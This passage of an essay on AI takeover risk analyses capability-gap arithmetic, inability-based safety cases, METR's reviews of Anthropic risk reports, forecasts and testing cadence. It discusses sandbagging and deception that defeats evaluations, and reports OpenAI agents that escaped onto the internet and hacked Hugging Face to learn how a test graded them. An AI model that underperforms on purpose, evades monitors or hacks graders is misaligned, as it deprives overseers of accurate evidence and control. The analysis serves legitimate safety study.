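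A simple model covers the cases in between. Give each ability a progress score for the year, drawn from a normal distribution, and let the gap close if the score is above average. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, then

chance that all three close = 1/8 + (3 ÷ 4π) × arcsin ρ

| Correlation between abilities | Chance that all three close within a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 18.5% |
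| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |

The chance could even be below 12.5% if the abilities compete for the same researchers and chips, so that progress on one delays another.

The evidence on a shared general ability supports a correlation between the two extremes. GPT-6 Astra brought large gains on both mathematics and unfamiliar games in one release, as expected if the two share a cause. But its gain at operating a computer was only about a ninth as large in log odds as its gain on the games, and models with nearly equal scores on Epoch AI's index have differed by 17 points on office work. A reasonable guess is a correlation of 0.5, which gives a chance of about 25%, but nobody has measured how strongly the abilities needed for a takeover are correlated.

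Gaps with a shared cause can also close at different times if they differ in size. Suppose ability rises by 14 index points a year, the recent trend for reasoning models, and three gaps are 5, 10 and 30 points wide. They would close after about 4, 9 and 26 months. The chance that all the gaps close also can't exceed the chance that the least likely one does. If the gap in physical action has only a 10% chance of closing, the chance that they all close is at most 10%, however strongly the abilities are linked. This is the best part of the sceptics' case, provided that the slow ability is necessary for a takeover.

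Whether the gaps close independently or from a single cause matters less over several years. If each open gap has a 50% chance of closing every year, the chance that all three have closed after three years is 67% if they are independent and 88% if they share a single cause. But the 50% might instead reflect uncertainty about whether a gap is shallow and will close within the year, or deep and will stay open for decades. In that case, the chance that all three have closed barely rises after the first year.

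### Safety arguments from inability

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it couldn't cause a particular harm even if it tried. This kind of argument is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the model's goals. To support it, a test has to show more than a low score:

1. Every serious route to the harm needs the tested ability.
2. The test is no harder than the real task, so a model that fails the test would fail in reality too.
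3. The score is low enough that better prompts, tools or extra computing power would not make up the difference.
4. The model was trying to succeed.
5. The result will still hold when the next test takes place.

Rare successes make the third condition harder to meet. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 74% chance of failing 300 tests in a row, but it would succeed about ten times in 10,000. Repeated attempts also give a developer more chances to notice. Anthropic's case depends partly on the argument that a misaligned model would probably try several times and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt.

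Weak elicitation undermines an inability argument. Suppose a model scores 20% on a test where the danger threshold is 50%. In the ARC comparisons, a better set-up closed about a third of the gap to a perfect score for some models and nearly all of it for others. The smaller improvement would raise this model to about 47%, just under the threshold, and the larger one would take it far past. A developer who tried only the plain set-up couldn't tell which case applied.

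The fourth condition fails if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight undetected. According to the LessWrong post, much of the rest of the case depends on this claim, because Anthropic treats the absence of observed misalignment as evidence that there is little of it. Deception therefore differs from the other three abilities, because once a model can deceive its testers, its low scores for planning or hacking no longer show that it lacks those abilities.

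### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training.

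The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that such methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

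METR had previously based risk judgments partly on what models couldn't do. In October 2025, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of the model's "limited capabilities". In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because the model had already saturated most of the relevant tests. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model couldn't do the work.

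That kind of support is getting weaker. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its two 2026 reports, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated.

In November, after getting much more access, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). This also affects the arithmetic, because AI systems that speed up AI research could be a single cause that closes several gaps together.

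### Fast closure or slow, uneven progress

In the scenario *AI 2027*, superhuman coding, superhuman AI research and superintelligence arrive within months of each other because AI systems do more and more of the research. Its writers track a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They wrote that "progress in agentic coding has been faster than we expected". Kokotajlo also shortened the tasks he thinks the milestone requires models to do with 80% reliability, from three years to one.

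At that point, events were estimated to be moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. By August, the estimate was 70% to 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), so a year of the scenario would take about 13 to 17 months. The update also revised its model to make very fast takeoffs less likely, because developers need time to train new systems before they can benefit from better software.

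Yudkowsky and colleagues expect less warning. They wrote in September that Anthropic had "stumbled upon" nation-state-level hacking ability in its Mythos model by March of that year. If that description is fair, a dangerous ability can emerge before anyone plans for it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and called it "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". According to a critic's summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they expect large economic and social effects to come slowly, because new methods, useful applications and widespread adoption each take time. On this view, closing a gap on a benchmark is only an early step towards changing who holds power.

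In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised part of this view in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They write that they "underplayed the importance of jaggedness", the unevenness of AI's abilities, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Over the summer, hundreds of OpenAI agents had got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to learn how a test was grading them.

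But Kapoor and Narayanan think these incidents support their continuity hypothesis, that rogue behaviour will become visible well before it does serious harm. The agents were still bad at covering their tracks, and known control methods would have stopped them. They therefore want more investment in controlling agents, which would help even if an agent's goals were bad.

This concession weakens the prerequisite argument when it is applied to harms short of a takeover. An uneven system can be excellent at hacking and poor at everything else, and Kapoor and Narayanan say agents can carry out cyberattacks autonomously. The continuity hypothesis also has a weakness, because people learn mainly about the agents that hide badly. The summer's incidents show that some agents fail clumsily first, but not that every dangerous ability will appear in a clumsy form before a competent one.

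### Warning time and repeat testing

Warning time is the period between the first sign of a dangerous ability and when it can do serious harm. Tests help only if the time between them, plus the time needed to analyse a result and act on it, is shorter than the warning time.

Suppose a route to takeover requires a model to do work that would take a person a month, or 20 working days. The time horizons of leading models have recently doubled about every 3.6 months. The table below shows the longest horizon a model could have at one test and still not exceed 20 days by the time anyone could respond to the next test.

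| Interval between tests | Time to analyse and act | Growth over both periods | Highest safe result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 5.7 times | 3.5 working days |
| 3 months | 3 months | 3.2 times | 6.3 working days |
| 1 month | 1 month | 1.5 times | 13.6 working days |

GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about five working days, so under these assumptions testing every six months would already be too infrequent. The month-long task is hypothetical, and a 50% time horizon is a crude measure of the abilities a takeover would need. The table is also based on steady growth, and a sudden jump would leave less time than it shows.

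According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months. The August report covers models as of 15 July, and METR published its two reviews 97 and 113 days later, by which time Anthropic had released newer models. Besides testing on a schedule, developers therefore need to repeat tests whenever they have a more capable model, a better harness or new tools for the model to use.

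Frequent testing is hard to do well. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Kinniment and colleagues add that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

Real incidents can also provide warning, but outsiders may hear of them late. Yudkowsky and colleagues say that OpenAI's agents began breaking loose in May and hacked other companies in July. OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that the situation was much worse than its first announcements had implied. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels, starting with Level 0 for normal operation. Level 1 covers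 worrying behaviour that appears only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed the 2026 incidents at Level 2. Such a scale gives useful warning if danger rises one level at a time, but a sudden gain in ability could make it skip levels.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can confidently put an upper bound on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems that improve themselves might suddenly become far more capable. Anthropic also lists sudden changes in capability as a limitation of its assessment. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their underlying evidence, so that other scientists can check any judgement that the risk is low.
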